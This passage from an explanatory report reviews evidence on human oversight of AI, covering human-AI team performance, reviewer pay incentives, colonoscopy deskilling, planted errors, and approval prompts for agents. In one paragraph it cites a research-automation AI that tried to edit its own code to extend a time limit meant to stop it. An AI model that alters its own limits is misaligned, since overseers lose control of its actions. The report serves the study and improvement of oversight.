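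The high ratios in the Cornell study are consistent with both views, since employers may have improved their tools or published only the good results. Researchers could learn more by following the same tools through several yearly audits and finding out what happened to those whose results stopped being published. No published study seems to have done this.

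## What experiments show about making human review work

Under New York City's law, an employer can avoid an audit by giving a person the main say in each decision. Researchers can test in experiments whether involving a person improves decisions, because they know the right answers and can compare people alone, the AI system alone and the two together.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results across different tasks using *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence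 interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Much depended on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
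| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. Organisations often buy an AI system because it does a task better than their staff, and if Vaccaro and colleagues are right, human review is least reliable in those cases.

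In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. Hardly any of the studies overlapped with the first set, but people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

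In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the few errors that would do the most harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives oversight three aims: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and having the person and machine together outperform either alone. It treats the last as the most demanding.

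An organisation may also not know whether its staff or its AI is better. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026), which shows that supervisors may never find out, partly because they verify a biased selection of outputs.

### Why attention costs more as errors become rare

Wharton School researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon concluded that the pay needed to keep a reviewer checking an AI's work rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to the school's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

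Suppose that checking one output properly takes two minutes, which the reviewer values at $1, and always reveals an error if there is one. A reviewer who earns money only by catching errors will need at least this much for each:

| AI error rate | Outputs checked per error caught | Reward needed per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $10 |
| 1% | 100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $1,000 |

The reward averages $1 per output in every row, so an employer who could recognise each error a reviewer catches might be able to afford it. At an error rate of 0.1%, checking makes financial sense only if a missed error does at least $1,000 of damage.

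Many employers can see only whether the final answer was right, and with a good AI system it nearly always is, even if the reviewer did nothing. An employer who rewards correct answers would therefore have to pay the $10, $100 or $1,000 for every correct output to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that more elaborate bonuses do not solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy, because the pay needed to keep reviewers working grows without limit as errors disappear.

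The reviewers in these models care only about money and effort, while many radiologists and recruiters also care about other things. Wharton's summary says that professional norms alone are not enough, but the proofs don't measure how much those norms help. The models do explain why a company might rationally choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert, or drop human review and accept occasional failures.

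### Skill loss and the Polish colonoscopy study

Even a motivated reviewer needs the skill to notice the AI's mistakes, and may lose that skill by relying on the AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

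The study was not a randomised comparison, and other things changed between the two periods. The patients differed, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said the increase may have left doctors more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with about 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for known differences, but Zhou notes that they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

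In a 2025 letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. This is harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails. In a published reply, the Polish researchers who ran the study called it hypothesis-generating.

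A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
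|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that switches its AI off, but less so for one that keeps using it and expects doctors to catch its mistakes.

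### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Of the remedies researchers propose, only one, choosing which cases get extra review, has support from a randomised trial in routine use. The evidence for the others comes mostly from laboratory studies, mathematical models or expert opinion.

One proposal is to have reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI system's. Research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Sweden's breast screening trial partly followed this principle but did not test it separately. The Polish researchers say that techniques for making people think before they accept AI advice might help, but that few studies have tested how these techniques affect outcomes that matter to patients.

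If reviewers must decide every case before seeing the AI's recommendation, the organisation saves no labour, so the method may be practical only for a sample of cases or for those with the highest stakes.

### Planting known errors

The EDPS suggests planting errors to measure reviewers' attention. Planted errors also solve the pay problem in the model by Yin and colleagues. If an employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $20 for each one caught, the bonus averages $1 per output, which makes the $1 check worth the reviewer's time however rare the real errors are.

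The planted cases must be ones the AI gets wrong. Companies that pay people to label data already mix in questions with known answers, but a reviewer can pass most of those by copying a good AI system. Reviewers may also learn to recognise artificial errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made. They tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers. A hospital using this scheme would need a reliable way to remove each planted error before it affected a patient.

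Any boost to attention may be brief. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising *AI agents*, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. After one intervening task without errors, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional test would do little to keep reviewers alert between tests.

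### Measuring whether overrides are right

In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Frequent overrides are therefore not necessarily a sign of careful review. Changing how the AI presented its advice, including whether it gave explanations, affected how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad.

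An organisation that audits its overrides, as the EDPS recommends, should therefore check whether they were right as well as how often they occur. This requires an independent way to find the right answer, which breast screening has but hiring mostly lacks. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, so that good results with the tool do not hide a loss of skill.

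### Explanations and training

Evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, they made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI explained its answers. The newer experiments used generative AI, which may give more useful explanations. But explanations could also raise scores by persuading people to follow a system that is usually right, which would not help them notice its errors. The researchers treat the 2026 result as exploratory because experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without them in other ways.

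Training seems insufficient by itself. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians who had training in AI literacy. The training may have reduced the problem, but it did not eliminate it. Retraining at Sainsbury's also did not prevent further wrongful ejections.

A different kind of training would have people regularly do the job without AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, compares this to pilots flying without autopilot and says reviewers should have to show they can override the system. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The Norwegian study's results are compatible with this advice, but the study did not test it, because the doctors stopped using AI altogether instead of alternating.

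### Fewer but better-chosen reviews

People who try to check every AI output may check each one poorly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers studied the participants' experience and did not test whether these strategies caught more errors.

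The strongest field evidence for selective review is the Swedish breast screening trial, in which a second radiologist read only the highest-risk examinations. But the trial doesn't support leaving low-risk cases to the software alone, because one radiologist still read those.

Selective review works only if the system can identify the cases that need a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed the difference in staffing costs.

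Bastani and Cachon's theoretical work similarly favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers then know where to look. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better joint performance when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though again this was only an association. Selective review still needs some random checks, because errors the system makes with high confidence will not be flagged for review.

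### Agents that act faster than people can approve

Many AI agents ask their user to approve individual actions, such as deleting a file or running a command. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that users who face repeated requests stop paying attention. If an agent asks for approval 300 times in a session and each request takes 20 seconds to review properly, the user would need 100 minutes to review them all.

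*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' file handling and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, often because users had chosen to allow everything. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically showing a command but not its effect on the files. Some cases involved both problems. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so they do not show how often approval fails.

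Checking the final result is not enough either. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe an AI system built to automate research. It was supposed to stop when an experiment exceeded its time limit, but during testing it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A user who saw only the finished experiment might not have noticed. Based partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that users need to understand the agent, observe its actions and control its behaviour to intervene in time.

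Better displays have not yet fixed human review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes confirming the goal before the agent starts, then letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and banning some altogether. It also suggests checkpoints from which users can undo mistakes. Requiring approval only for risky actions would focus users' attention where it matters most, but the paper doesn't test whether approval decisions improve and leaves that to future studies. Undoing also has limits, since restoring a deleted file is easier than recalling an email.

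### Can oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An institution can adopt a doubtful algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the employee who reviews the output, even if that employee cannot catch the errors. Green would require institutions to justify using the system at all. Passi and Singh add that the reviewer may take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely.

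Gaube and colleagues are more optimistic. They hold that oversight can work if organisations assign people to it, give them training, time and clear responsibilities, and judge the oversight by whether it reduces harm. In their framework, some people review individual cases while others look for patterns over days or weeks, which could reveal errors like the bias in Optum's health-risk score. The framework is a proposal, and they accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some settings.

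The two sides therefore disagree less about whether oversight can fail than about what should happen before a system goes into use. Experiments such as the University of Washington's, in which reviewers largely followed biased hiring recommendations, support Green's position. The Swedish trial shows that a system with human review can work well, but its organisers measured the results instead of assuming that radiologists would catch the errors. A rule requiring such evidence before wide use would satisfy much of Green's objection, but it would have to allow supervised trials, because the Swedish researchers could get their evidence only by using the AI on real patients.
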